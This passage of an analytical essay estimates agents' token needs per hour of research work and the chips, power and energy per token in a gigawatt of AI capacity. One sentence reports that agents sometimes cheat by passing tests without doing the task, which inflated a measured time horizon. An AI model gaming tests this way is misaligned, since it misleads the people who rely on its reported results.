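Failed attempts often use more tokens than successful ones. Bai and colleagues compared problems that all eight models solved with problems that none solved. Every model tended to use more tokens on the unsolved problems, from under half a million more for GPT-5 to about 2 million more for Kimi-K2. The models often kept rereading and re-editing the same files instead of stopping. If a failed attempt uses 50% more tokens than a successful one, a success rate of 46% multiplies k by 2.8.

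Retries are also less useful than the formula assumes. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeds on about a third, always fails on another third, and has mixed results on the rest. If it succeeds half the time on the mixed tasks, its overall success rate is 50%, and the formula predicts two attempts per finished task no matter how often the agent retries.

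| Attempts allowed per task | Share of tasks finished | Attempts used per finished task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2.0 |
| 2 | 58% | 2.6 |
| 3 | 63% | 3.1 |

Each extra round uses more tokens and finishes fewer tasks, because a growing share of the remaining tasks is impossible for the agent. Starting over also discards what the agent learned. On 17 tasks in *EdgeBench*, Opus 4.8 scored 43.0 with one continuous 12-hour run and 36.1 with the best of six separate two-hour runs.

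Then somebody has to check the work. METR thinks that reviewing, correcting and understanding AI-written code in detail likely takes more than 10% of the time needed to write it, at least in some areas. Let c be the time a person spends checking an attempt, as a share of the time the task would take that person. An attempt at a one-hour task then saves p hours on average and costs c hours, so

r = k / (p − c)

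With a success rate p of 0.46 and c = 0.1, r is 2.8 times k. If p is 0.25, r is 6.7 times k. If another agent does the checking, the check adds tokens to k instead of counting toward c. At a 46% success rate, a check that uses 20% as many tokens as the attempt makes r 2.6 times the original k.

Skipping the check makes p look better than it is. Agents sometimes cheat, for example by passing the test without doing the task. When METR counted such runs as successes, the time horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max rose from 2 hours and 42 minutes to 3 hours and 50 minutes.

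### Low, middle and high values

These corrections apply to estimates based on single attempts, such as Epoch AI's range for GPT-5. The NanoGPT figures and records of everyday use already include failed attempts, so they should not be corrected again.

The low case uses the speed of human thought and assumes no failures. The Gotree estimate is lower, but few research problems have such an exact specification. The middle case sets k to 100,000, the bottom of Epoch AI's range for GPT-5, because newer models get further in the same time and the GPT-5 counts may include input tokens. The result, 280,000, is near the low end of the NanoGPT estimate. The high case combines the top of the GPT-5 range with the success rate for model-serving code. All three cases assume that agents can do the work at all.

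| Case | k | p | c | r, tokens per hour | r, tokens per second | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 30,000 | 1 | 0 | 30,000 | 8 | A model token is worth as much as a token of human thought, and every attempt succeeds |
| Middle | 100,000 | 0.46 | 0.1 | 280,000 | 78 | Token use at the low end for one-hour software tasks, with October's success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks and human checking |
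| High | 1,000,000 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 6.7 million | 1,900 | Token use at the high end for one-hour software tasks, with three of four attempts failing and human checking |

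## What one gigawatt contains

The number of tokens a gigawatt can produce depends on how many accelerators, the chips that run the model, it can power. Accelerators receive 50% to 70% of a data center's power, according to a figure cited in *Where Do the Joules Go?* (Chung, Wu and colleagues, 2026). The rest goes to cooling, networking, storage and ordinary servers, or is lost as heat in the equipment that converts voltages.

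### From the grid connection to the chip

Meta's *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually detailed account of a site with about 83,000 GB200 chips, which belong to NVIDIA's Blackwell generation. Power enters through 60 main switchboards, 12 in each of five buildings. Meta planned for 3 megawatts at each switchboard, with 2.7 for computing equipment and 0.3 for cooling and other mechanical systems, which makes 180 megawatts for the whole site. Meta calls it a 150-megawatt data center, which matches its older convention of counting 2.5 megawatts of computing equipment per switchboard.

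| Use of the power at Meta's site | Megawatts (rounded) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling and other mechanical systems | 18 | 10% |
| Network between racks, storage, support servers, rack cooling units, reserves | 48 | 26% |
| Inside the racks: host processors, switches, fans, conversion losses | 35 | 19% |
| AI chips, at 960 watts each | 80 | 44% |

The chips' share is below Chung and colleagues' range partly because Meta capped each chip at 960 watts rather than NVIDIA's rated 1,200. Meta also gave each chip its own host processor (the ordinary processor that feeds it data) and twice the network bandwidth of NVIDIA's reference design, which has one host processor for every two chips.

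PUE, the ratio of facility power to computing power, reflects only the first row of the table. Here it is 3 / 2.7, or 1.11. This is slightly low because Meta counts the fan units that cool each rack's liquid as computing equipment.

NVIDIA's *Scaling Token Factory Revenue and AI Efficiency by Maximizing Performance per Watt* gives a PUE of about 1.25 for Blackwell systems and 1.1 for Vera Rubin, the next generation. About 20% of a Blackwell system's capacity relies on air cooling, while Rubin racks use only liquid and accept water at 45°C. In many climates, outside air can cool water that warm, so chillers rarely run. According to NVIDIA, a site in Ireland might need extra cooling only in the hottest part of the year, but one in Arizona would need it for much of the year.

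Using a yearly average PUE can overstate how many chips fit, because the site must stay under its fixed grid connection limit even on the hottest afternoon. At Meta's site, cooling power briefly exceeded the planned amount in summer.

NVIDIA also gives a power budget for a 100-megawatt site. Facility overhead takes 20 megawatts, rack losses take 10, and failures, restarts and checkpointing (saving a job's progress) account for another 10, which leaves 60 for AI work. The last deduction represents working time lost on chips that the site already powers. It belongs in the formula's load factor U, and subtracting it from P as well would count it twice.

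### Four power figures for one chip

A chip's stated power use can refer to at least four quantities, which differ by more than a factor of two for the GB200.

| Figure | GB200 | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Rated power | 1,200 W | The chip and its memory at the highest setting |
| Power while serving | About 880 W (estimate) | The chip and its memory during inference |
| Provisioned computing power per chip | 1,950 W at Meta's site | Also a share of host processors, network, storage and support servers |
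| Facility power per chip | 1,870 to 2,170 W | Also cooling and losses outside the racks |

Rated power, or thermal design power, is a planning limit. Chips usually draw less when they generate tokens, because they spend much of the time waiting for memory. In *InferenceMAX™*, Chen, Patel and Nishball (2025) expect that a system limited by memory speed never reaches its rated power. Chung and colleagues measured two other NVIDIA chips and found that they draw more power at larger batch sizes.

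The estimate of 880 watts comes from inference tests in which NVIDIA reduced the power reserved for a rack of 72 GB200 chips from 125 to 90 kilowatts without losing throughput. At 90 kilowatts, the rack uses 1,250 watts per chip, including the power for its other equipment. If chips take 70% of rack power, as they do at Meta, each chip uses about 880 watts.

Provisioned power is what the operator sets aside, whether or not the equipment draws it. Meta's 162 megawatts for computing equipment, divided by 83,000 chips, is 1,950 watts per chip. Cooling brings the total to 180 megawatts, or 2,170 watts per chip. SemiAnalysis calculates a lower facility figure of 1,870 watts per chip, which it calls all-in power, by adding cooling and electrical losses to the rated power of every component. Meta's figure is higher partly because of its extra processors and network equipment, and partly because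 its racks do not fill every switchboard evenly. Ardestani and colleagues found that this imbalance leaves 5% to 10% of the power unusable.

Dividing a gigawatt by the chip's rated 1,200 watts gives 833,000 chips, which is too many because the rating excludes cooling and other overhead. SemiAnalysis' all-in power figure per chip includes that overhead and gives 535,000. Multiplying the all-in figure by a PUE of 1.25 would count cooling twice and lower the result to 428,000.

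SemiAnalysis also reports its benchmark results per megawatt of all-in provisioned power. P in the formula must therefore be provisioned power, even though a site that provisions a gigawatt usually draws less.

### Racks and chips per gigawatt

An NVL72 is an NVIDIA rack of 72 chips that work as one system. For the GB200 and GB300 versions, the table uses SemiAnalysis' figures for all-in power per chip, such as 2.12 kilowatts for the GB300.

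The Vera Rubin rows start from rack power instead. In the inference tests, NVIDIA initially reserved 136 kilowatts for a Rubin rack, but the rack's maximum setting requires 227. At Meta, the network between racks adds about 11% to rack power, and storage and support servers add 10%, so the table uses rack power multiplied by 1.21 and then by PUE. The table also lists the GB200 on this basis because the two methods give quite different answers.

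The table's Google system is Ironwood, the seventh-generation Tensor Processing Unit (TPU). Google announced it in April 2025 and said that a pod of 9,216 chips needs nearly 10 megawatts. The table applies a PUE of 1.09 to this figure, on the assumption that it excludes facility cooling.

| System | Facility power | Division | Racks | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GB200 NVL72, all-in power | 1.87 kW per chip | 1,000,000 / 1.87 | 7,400 | 535,000 |
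| GB200 NVL72, from rack power | 125 × 1.21 × 1.25 = 189 kW per rack | 1,000,000 / 189 | 5,300 | 381,000 |
| GB300 NVL72, all-in power | 2.12 kW per chip | 1,000,000 / 2.12 | 6,600 | 472,000 |
| Vera Rubin NVL72, inference setting | 136 × 1.21 × 1.1 = 181 kW per rack | 1,000,000 / 181 | 5,500 | 398,000 |
| Vera Rubin NVL72, maximum setting | 227 × 1.21 × 1.1 = 302 kW per rack | 1,000,000 / 302 | 3,300 | 238,000 |
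| Google Ironwood TPU | 10 × 1.09 = 10.9 MW per pod | 1,000 / 10.9 | 13,200 | 846,000 |

The Rubin rows assume a PUE that only suitable sites will reach. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) uses the same PUE for all liquid-cooled systems because most data centers have to accommodate a variety of hardware. At a PUE of 1.25, the Rubin counts would be 12% lower. Fewer chips need not mean less output, since each Rubin chip generates more tokens than a GB200.

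Meta's site has 83,000 chips on 180 megawatts, or 461,000 chips per gigawatt, which is between the two GB200 estimates. Scaling from the advertised 150 megawatts gives 553,000, more than either estimate, because the 150 megawatts leaves out cooling.

Announcements for larger sites give only round numbers. In September 2025, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said 10 gigawatts equals 4 to 5 million chips, or 400,000 to 500,000 per gigawatt. A month later, Anthropic announced a deal for up to a million Google TPUs and "well over a gigawatt" of capacity. That implies fewer than a million TPUs per gigawatt, which is consistent with the Ironwood estimate.

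Operators can also fit in more chips by running each one at lower power. In Meta's simulations of training, lowering the limit from 1,200 to 1,000 watts per chip made each chip 5% slower but raised the cluster's total output by 9%. Inference should lose even less speed, because the chip's memory bandwidth stays the same down to about 1,000 watts, though it falls by 15% at 800 watts.

According to NVIDIA's own tests, its software for shifting unused power between racks could let a site hold 39% more GB200 racks or 35% more Rubin racks on the same power. That would raise the lower GB200 estimate from 381,000 to about 529,000 chips, close to the all-in figure.

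### The load factor

Uptime Institute's *The problem with energy per token* (2026) notes that the same AI cluster can deliver very different amounts of output depending on how people configure and use it. Benchmarks measure a cluster under favorable conditions. For example, InferenceMAX, the first version of SemiAnalysis' benchmark, sends requests as fast as the system accepts them, so the batch stays full. *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) notes that its cost calculations from such results do not account for downtime or underutilization. The load factor U corrects for both.

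Public demand varies over the day. If the busiest hour needs every available chip and the average hour needs 60% as many, the fleet averages at most 60% of its maximum output. Operators also keep spare capacity so that users don't have to wait when a rack fails, and they take machines offline for maintenance. With invented but plausible values of 10% for spare capacity and 5% for downtime, U is 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.95, or 0.51, near the middle of *Position*'s observed range of 0.3 to 0.7.

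When a fleet generates fewer tokens, its power use falls by a smaller proportion, because chips with nearly empty batches use much more energy per token. Chung and colleagues found that larger batches can cut energy per token by a factor of three to five.

### Why peak arithmetic is a different measure

Epoch AI's utilization of 5% to 30% is a share of peak arithmetic, so it cannot be used as U. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had the equivalent of 480,000 H100s (an older NVIDIA chip) for inference, enough for about 10²⁵ arithmetic operations a day. At a peak of roughly 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second each, those chips could perform 8 × 10²⁵ a day. The estimate therefore implies that they reach about 12% of their peak, but this doesn't mean that they are idle 88% of the time.

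The earlier example of a rack running Kimi K2.6 shows why. At 800 tokens every 0.87 milliseconds, it generates about 920,000 tokens per second. Each token takes around 64 billion operations, two for each active parameter, so the rack performs 59 quadrillion operations per second. A GB200 rack can theoretically perform 720 quadrillion at the low numerical precision common in inference. The rack therefore uses 8% of its peak arithmetic, even though its batch is full, its memory is in constant use, and its U is 1.

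Multiplying the rack's T(s) by 8% would therefore make N twelve times too small.

Peak arithmetic capacity can also change without changing output. The GB300 has 50% more low-precision arithmetic capacity than the GB200 but the same memory bandwidth. If the Kimi rack used GB300 chips and memory bandwidth remained the limit, it would generate the same number of tokens while its arithmetic utilization fell from 8% to about 5%.

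### Why research agents could keep a fleet busier

A fleet of research agents could run at a higher U than one that serves the public. Agents can work through a queue of tasks at any hour, and a delay of a few minutes rarely matters to a project that takes days. The operator can therefore keep less capacity in reserve and restart a task on another rack after a failure. A lab could also run research agents on its public fleet at night, when fewer customers need it.

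This works only if the queue of tasks stays full. In August, OpenAI had an average of only about 0.74 agents running per researcher at any moment. If people have to assign the tasks and check the results, the agents may run out of work overnight. Agents also stop writing while they wait for a test or a training run, so the fleet needs enough other work to fill the gaps.

Even with a full queue, failures and restarts would waste some power. In NVIDIA's budget, 70 megawatts remain after facility overhead and rack losses, and 60 of them do useful work, so U is about 0.86. Part of the 10-megawatt loss comes from checkpointing, which is mainly needed in training, so an inference fleet might do slightly better. For a research fleet, the bottom of the observed range, 0.3, is a reasonable low value for U. The top of that range, 0.7, can serve as the middle value and 0.86 as the high one.

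## Energy per token on current accelerators

The formula also needs T(s), the inverse of the facility energy that each output token takes.

### Where the energy goes

A chip uses energy to fetch data from memory, to do arithmetic, and to stay on. For NVIDIA's H100, *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (Vartziotis, Kosteli and colleagues, 2026) uses figures of 11.68 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for each bit fetched and 0.52 picojoules for each 16-bit operation. Every token needs one multiplication and one addition per weight. Fetching a 16-bit weight therefore takes about 187 picojoules, and the two operations together take about 1 picojoule.

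Larger batches reduce the energy per token because the requests share each read of the model's weights. Kimi K2.6's weights fill 500 gigabytes, and one full read takes about 47 joules at the H100's energy per byte. In a batch of 800 requests, each token's share is 0.06 joules. Each token also requires a read of its request's own KV cache, which is about 280 megabytes at 8,500 tokens of context and takes 0.03 joules to read. The arithmetic for one output token adds roughly 0.03 to 0.04 joules if the GB200 chips draw their full rated power while computing.

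Chips running a mixture-of-experts model read only the blocks of weights (experts) that the current tokens need, so a small batch uses only part of the model. For GLM-5, an open model with 744 billion parameters, chips serving a single request read about 21 gigabytes of weights per token, according to SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*. The whole model takes up 372 gigabytes at 4 bits per weight. A batch of 800 requests reads nearly all of it, which comes to less than half a gigabyte per token.

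*TokenJoule* (Karfakis, Yao and colleagues, 2026) calculates energy by adding up the energy of each fetch and operation, plus the chip's constant power draw multiplied by the running time. Running time alone is a poor guide to energy use, since some runs on the older A100 chip took nearly the same time but differed by up to 6.6 times in energy. Very small batches also waste arithmetic, because the chip multiplies matrices in blocks of fixed size and pads the gaps with zeros. With small batches of Llama-3.1-8B, the A100 did up to 64 times as many operations as the model needed.

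### Epoch AI's model of one rack

Epoch AI's model of Kimi K2.6 on a GB200 rack estimates how long each stage takes. It assumes that a stage lasts as long as the slower of its two parts, arithmetic and memory traffic. In prefill, the arithmetic takes

time = B × L × (2A / F₄ + 2(d_k + d_v) × L × H / F₈)

B is the number of requests in the batch, L is the number of input tokens per request, and A is the number of active parameters. F₄ and F₈ are the rack's operations per second at 4-bit and 8-bit precision. The second term covers attention, the step in which the model compares each token with the rest of the text. H is the number of attention heads, which make these comparisons in parallel, counted over all layers. d_k and d_v are the lengths of the vectors the heads compare and combine, respectively. This term grows with the square of L, so doubling the input length quadruples the attention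 work.

In decode, the memory traffic takes longer than the arithmetic. For every output token, the rack reads all the weights (W bytes) and the KV cache of every request (V bytes per token of context) at memory bandwidth M:

time per output token = (W + V × L × B) / M

Here L is the current context length, W is 500 gigabytes, V is about 35 kilobytes and M is 576 terabytes per second. For requests with 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, the times in milliseconds are:

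| Stage | Arithmetic | Memory traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill, 8,000 tokens | 1 × B | 0.9 + 0.0005 × B |
| Decode, 1,000 tokens | 0.5 × B | 868 + 0.5 × B |

While decode waits for memory, the idle arithmetic units can start on the next batch's prefill. A full cycle therefore takes 1.5 × B milliseconds (all the arithmetic) or 869 + 0.5 × B milliseconds (all the memory traffic), whichever is longer. The two are equal at 869 requests. Below that, larger batches raise throughput, from 109,000 tokens per second at 100 requests to 374,000 at 400 and 667,000 at 869. Above it, extra requests make each one slower without raising throughput.

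The crossover depends partly on rounding. Epoch AI also gives the decode arithmetic as 0.3 milliseconds per request, which would put the crossover near 1,090 requests. Longer inputs lower it much more, to about 130 requests at 25,000 input tokens, because attention arithmetic grows quickly with input length.

Speculative decoding produces more tokens per read of the weights. A small draft model proposes several tokens, and the main model checks them all in one pass. Epoch AI estimates that this triples decode throughput at a given batch size but raises total throughput by a factor of only 1.6 to 2, because it doesn't speed up prefill. It also lets the rack reach its arithmetic limit with a smaller batch. If the memory time in the formula falls to a third, the crossover drops from 869 requests to about 220, ignoring the arithmetic spent on rejected drafts.

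### Output and joules per rack

These times assume perfect hardware. Epoch AI corrected them by fitting three values to 111 benchmark runs of Kimi K2.5, which has the same architecture. In the fit, the chips reach about 65% of their peak arithmetic speed and 30% of their peak memory bandwidth, and each decode step takes an extra 5 milliseconds. The bandwidth figure is low partly because it also covers communication between chips, which Epoch AI's model leaves out.

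With these corrections, Epoch AI estimates the combined output of the 27,000 GB200 and 21,000 GB300 racks sold by the end of 2025. Dividing by 48,000 gives the average output per rack. SemiAnalysis' all-in power figures come to about 135 kilowatts for a GB200 rack and 153 for a GB300 rack, so the table uses 140 kilowatts for the mix.

| Input / output tokens per request | All racks, tokens per second | Per rack | Joules per output token |
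|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 / 1,000 | 20 billion | 417,000 | 0.34 |
| 25,000 / 1,000 | 6 billion | 125,000 | 1.1 |
| 128,000 / 1,000 | 500 million | 10,400 | 13 |

The higher estimate of 189 kilowatts for a GB200 rack would raise these energy figures by about a third.

Much of this energy goes to processing the input. In the first row, prefill takes 1 of the 1.5 milliseconds of arithmetic per request, so about two-thirds of the 0.34 joules goes to the eight input tokens behind each output token. The input in the last row is 16 times as long, which multiplies the weight arithmetic by 16 and the attention arithmetic by 256. Epoch AI treats every request as new, but an agent can reuse input that the chips have already processed, so 13 joules is too high for most agent work.

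### A check against the benchmark

SemiAnalysis has measured the same model at the same request size. Its *Kimi K2.5/K2.6/K2.7-Code 1T · Performance per Dollar* lists a GB200 chip at $1.86 an hour and a million tokens at $0.058 when each user receives 64 tokens per second. These prices imply 641,000 tokens per second for a rack of 72 chips.

The dashboard describes this figure in one place as per output token and in another as per total token. The number of simultaneous requests shows that it is per total token. About 1,203 requests at 64 tokens per second produce 77,000 output tokens per second, far fewer than 641,000. If the 641,000 includes eight input tokens for every output token, it contains about 71,000 output tokens, which is close to 77,000. A benchmarked rack therefore produces about a sixth of the output Epoch AI estimates and uses about 1.9 joules of facility energy per output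 token. Output could be lower still, because for setups with separate prefill and decode chips, the dashboard divides by only one of the two groups of chips.

Batch size and speculative decoding explain much of the gap. With Epoch AI's fitted values, a decode step for 1,203 requests takes (0.87 + 0.6) / 0.30 + 5 = 9.9 milliseconds. Without speculative decoding, each request would get about 100 tokens per second, and the rack would produce 120,000 tokens per second, 1.6 times the measured output. To reach 400,000, the rack would need to accept several drafted tokens per step or serve about 11,400 requests at 35 tokens per second, the minimum speed Epoch AI allows. The largest batch in SemiAnalysis' comparison has about a tenth as many requests.

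The benchmark figure therefore better reflects what operators have achieved at 64 tokens per second, while Epoch AI's figure is closer to an upper limit for slow streams. Epoch AI notes that its uncorrected model overestimated the benchmark runs by a factor of five on average, and that the largest runs it had for this model used much less than a full rack.

### Measured joules

Chung and colleagues ran 46 models on seven kinds of task, including image and video tasks, in 1,858 configurations on H100 and newer B200 chips. They waited until each system was fully busy, then divided the energy the chips used by the number of tokens they produced. Among the text tasks, reasoning used 25 times as much energy per response as ordinary conversation, about 4,600 joules against 184. The reasoning responses were about ten times as long, and each token also took more energy.

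Qwen 3 32B used 0.312 joules per token on a B200 for reasoning and 0.151 for conversation. Long reasoning answers fill the chip's memory with KV cache, so at most 128 requests fit at once, compared with 512 for conversation. The smaller batch explains only part of the difference, since conversation took 0.209 joules per token at the same batch size of 128. At least some of the rest comes from the longer KV cache that the chip must read for each token.

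Vellaisamy, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads*, split the energy of a batch into a fixed part and a part that grows with the output:

energy of the batch = fixed energy + output tokens per request × energy per step

Prefill and setup use a fixed amount of energy, which longer outputs spread over more tokens. For Llama-3.2-1B with 4,000 tokens of context and a batch of 16, raising the output from 10 to 512 tokens cut the energy per token from 7.46 joules to 0.72, even though the whole batch used five times as much energy. Energy per token rises again for very long outputs because each new token requires reading a longer KV cache. Llama-3.1-8B used 0.55 joules per token for 128-token answers and 2.36 for 8,192-token answers.

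The most exact account of decode comes from Niu, Sencer and colleagues (2026), in *The Token-Energy Law of LLM Decode*. For the 14-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-14B on a GB300 chip, they find

joules per output token = 0.017 + 0.116 × G_w + 0.193 × G_kv + 199 × τ

G_w is the gigabytes of weights read per output token (weight size divided by batch size), G_kv is the gigabytes of KV cache read and written per output token, and τ is the seconds the chip takes per output token across the whole batch. The coefficient for weights is close to 0.093 joules per gigabyte, the value implied by the H100's energy per bit. In 374 test runs on three models, the average error for each set of conditions was at most 3.73%. Without the time term, the largest errors on the GB300 rose to between 28% and 35%.

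Niu and colleagues tested only dense models, which use all their weights for every token. They warn that the formula does not carry over to mixture-of-experts models. In those models, two batches of the same size can need different amounts of weight data, depending on which experts their tokens use.

Measured values span more than two orders of magnitude:

| Model | Active parameters | Chips | Batch | Joules per output token, chips only |
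|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 32B, conversation | 32 billion | 1 B200 | 512 | 0.15 |
| Qwen 3 32B, reasoning | 32 billion | 1 B200 | 128 | 0.31 |
| Qwen 3 235B, reasoning | 22 billion | 4 B200 | largest tested | about 0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 6,144 tokens of context | 7 billion | 1 GH200 | 12 | 0.32 |
| OLMoE, short request | about 1 billion | 1 H200 | 16 | 1.8 |
| OLMoE, short request | about 1 billion | 1 H200 | 1 | 22 |

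OLMoE, the smallest model in the table, uses the most energy per token. It ran on general-purpose software with only ten output tokens per request, so its absolute figures are a poor guide to energy use in a well-run fleet. They do show how inefficient a mixture-of-experts model is when few requests share its weights.

SemiAnalysis' *Energy per token* does not treat chip measurements and figures based on provisioned facility power as interchangeable. A GB200 draws about 880 watts while serving and takes up 1,870 watts of facility power, so doubling the chip energy gives a rough conversion. Qwen 3 235B would then use about 0.8 joules per token. This falls between Epoch AI's 0.34 and the benchmark's 1.9 for Kimi K2.6, though the Qwen tests had much shorter inputs and ran on four chips rather than a rack. In Patel and colleagues' tests of DeepSeek R1 at 60 tokens per second, each chip in a GB200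 rack produced almost three times as many tokens as a B200 in an ordinary server.

### Model size and number precision

A model's active parameters determine the amount of weight arithmetic per token, but its total size also affects energy use. Qwen 3 30B, a mixture-of-experts model with 3 billion active parameters, used 3.56 times less energy per token than the dense 32B model. The 235B version used more energy per token than the dense model, even though it has only 22 billion active parameters. It doesn't fit on one chip, and spreading a model over several chips adds communication.

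Lower precision reduces the bytes per weight and the energy each arithmetic operation takes. For a model of roughly 65 billion parameters on the H100 with a batch of 8, *Position* lists about 3.5 joules per token at 16 bits and 1.2 joules at 4 bits. These figures come from different studies, so software may account for some of the difference. In Chung and colleagues' controlled comparisons, 8-bit versions of models used more energy than 16-bit versions in all seven tests with batches of 8 to 16, by a median of 30%. With batches of 65 to 256, they used a median of 11% less. The 8-bit versions need extra conversion steps, and small batches leave the faster arithmetic units underused.

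Kimi K2.6 uses 4-bit weights. By Epoch AI's formula, moving to 8 bits would raise the arithmetic per request from 1.5 to about 2.3 milliseconds and cut the rack's maximum output by about a third. Vera Rubin chips can store weights at about 3 bits. According to Ibarra and colleagues, this would shrink the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 from about 1,490 gigabytes to 1,090, cutting weight traffic by about a quarter. Whether the model stays as accurate depends on how well eight distinct values can represent each block of weights.

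### Scaling to closed models

The leading labs don't disclose the size, attention design or numerical precision of their best models, or the batch sizes they run them at. Kimi K2.6 is a useful reference because its design is public, but it was already behind the frontier in May, when it scored 8 points below OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on Epoch AI's capabilities index.

Prices give an indirect estimate of the difference. GPT-5.5's price per output token is 7.5 times Kimi K2.6's, at a similar speed. Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI keeps half the price as gross margin, while Kimi's developer charges roughly what serving costs. On that guess, GPT-5.5 costs about 3.75 times as much to serve. On an agent's mix of tokens, $300 buys 5 million output tokens from Claude Opus 4.7 and 25 million from Kimi K2.6, so Opus 4.7's price is 5 times as high. If Anthropic also had a 50% margin, Opus 4.7 would cost about 2.5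 times as much to serve.

The serving cost then gives an estimate of active parameters. With 8,000 input tokens, Kimi's arithmetic takes 1.5 milliseconds per request, about 0.8 milliseconds for the weights and the rest for attention. A model that needs 3.75 times as much arithmetic has about 120 billion active parameters if attention arithmetic grows in proportion, and about 200 billion if it stays the same. Both estimates are within Epoch AI's range of 50 to 300 billion for the earlier GPT-5.

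Estimating energy from a known model size requires three separate adjustments. Weight arithmetic grows with active parameters, weight traffic grows with total parameters divided by the batch size, and attention and KV traffic grow with context length and the model's internal dimensions. Multiplying the energy by the ratio of active parameters overstates the increase at long context, where attention dominates. The operation count also needs checking, because Vartziotis and colleagues use six operations per parameter for each token, the usual figure for training, while Epoch AI uses two for inference.

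The table gives T per facility megawatt for a model the size of Kimi K2.6 and for a larger one that uses 3.75 times as much energy per token. All rows assume current Blackwell racks. In early tests with DeepSeek R1, Vera Rubin produced about twice the GB300's output per megawatt at speeds up to 100 tokens per second, according to Ibarra and colleagues.

| Input / output tokens per request | Basis | T, 32 billion active parameters | T, larger model |
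|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 / 1,000 | Epoch AI, at least 35 tokens per second per stream | 3.0 million | 790,000 |
| 8,000 / 1,000 | SemiAnalysis benchmark, 64 tokens per second per stream | 530,000 | 140,000 |
| 25,000 / 1,000 | Epoch AI, at least 35 tokens per second per stream | 890,000 | 240,000 |
| 25,000 / 1,000 | Epoch AI, reduced by the benchmark's shortfall at 8,000 | 160,000 | 42,000 |
| 128,000 / 1,000 | Epoch AI, at least 35 tokens per second per stream | 74,000 | 20,000 |

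## What agent sessions add: long context, repeated input and tool calls

Research agents send inputs as long as those Epoch AI used for its figure of 13 joules per output token, but most of the text repeats earlier inputs. The session record grows with every command the agent runs and every file it opens, and the model receives the whole record again before writing each short reply.

### Recorded sessions

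SemiAnalysis built AgentX, a benchmark of how well hardware serves agents, from real sessions. The firm's staff routed their agent traffic through a proxy, which recorded over 8,000 sessions and 610 billion tokens (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026, *AgentX*). The benchmark uses 393 of these sessions, all from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. To protect privacy, the published data contain no text, only the size and timing of each request and codes that show which parts repeat earlier input. The benchmark replaces the missing text with synthetic text and replays the sessions, sending each request only after the requests it depends on have finished.

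The median request in the dataset has 142,016 input tokens and 444 output tokens. In the runs with DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open model with 49 billion active parameters, the medians were about 88,000 input tokens and 413 output tokens, or 213 input tokens for each output token. One request in ten had more than 272,000 input tokens.

LMCache (2026), a project that makes caching software, found a similar pattern when it replayed 739 Claude Code conversations with a median length of an hour. The median input grew from 20,160 tokens at the start to 115,008 at the end. With unlimited storage, a cache could have supplied 96.9% of the input.

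AgentX includes only sessions with at least 20 requests, according to SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Benchmark for LLM Inference*, so it may overstate the length of ordinary sessions. An agent that works on a research problem for days would easily make that many requests.

### What caching saves and what it still costs

The KV cache entries for a token depend only on that token and the text before it. If a new request starts with the same text as an earlier one, the server can reuse the stored entries up to the first difference and run prefill only on the rest. If the text changes near the beginning, the server can't reuse any of the entries after the change.

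The hit rate is the share of input tokens that a server takes from the cache instead of recomputing. A hit saves the prefill arithmetic, but the cache still takes up memory. At Kimi K2.6's 35 kilobytes per token, 88,000 tokens of context fill about 3.1 gigabytes. In one AgentX run of DeepSeek V4 Pro, eight B300 chips had room for about 43 million cached tokens, or 112,000 for each of the 384 sessions they served, and 91% of input came from the chips' own memory. Eight B200 chips have a third less memory but had room for only 22 million cached tokens, because the model's weights take up the same space on both. With 196 sessions, 73% of input came from the B200 chips' own memory and nearly 20% from the host's ordinary memory.

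Operators often run prefill and decode on separate chips, so the cache has to cross a network before the first output token appears. If the two groups of chips divide the cache differently, a single transfer can break into thousands of small pieces. In a test of MiniMax M3 with five simultaneous sessions, combining those pieces cut the 99th-percentile transfer time from 26.74 seconds to 0.125 seconds.

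Even with a perfect cache hit, the model must still read the cache for each output token. Reading 3.1 gigabytes takes about 0.29 joules at the H100's energy per byte, roughly five times each token's share of the energy for reading the model weights in a batch of 800. DeepSeek V4 reduces the energy for cache reads with sparse attention, which selects a limited number of cache entries to read.

A miss occurs when the server has deleted the entries to make room, or when a request reaches a machine that never had them. The server can sometimes copy the entries back from slower memory, but otherwise it has to process the whole record again. In a test on AMD hardware, reloading 32,000 tokens took about 0.32 seconds, compared with 2.5 seconds to recompute them.

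Poor routing can cause many of these misses. One GB200 configuration kept a separate cache in each of four groups of chips, and its hit rate was 28.8% when 96.0% was possible. vLLM (2026), the project behind a widely used open-source program for running models, tried several ways of spreading sessions evenly over the chips, and all of them did worse than returning each session to the chips that had served it before.

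### One turn with and without a hit

The median DeepSeek V4 Pro request has 88,000 input tokens and 413 output tokens. A cache hit rate of 96% leaves 3,520 input tokens to process. Each token needs about 98 billion operations, two for each active parameter. The prices used here are Anthropic's for Claude Opus 5, which are $0.50 per million cached input tokens, $5 per million fresh input tokens and $25 per million output tokens.

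| | No hit | 96% hit |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh input tokens | 88,000 | 3,520 |
| Arithmetic for input, trillions of operations | 8,624 | 345 |
| Arithmetic for output, trillions of operations | 40 | 40 |
| Cost of cached input | $0 | $0.042 |
| Cost of fresh input | $0.440 | $0.018 |
| Cost of output | $0.010 | $0.010 |
| Total cost | $0.450 | $0.070 |

The cache hit cuts the arithmetic by a factor of 22 and the price by a factor of 6. The operation counts leave out attention, and including it would widen the gap. The prices leave out Anthropic's charge for writing to the cache. Even with the cache hit, the input takes more than eight times as much arithmetic as the output.

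### From total tokens to output tokens

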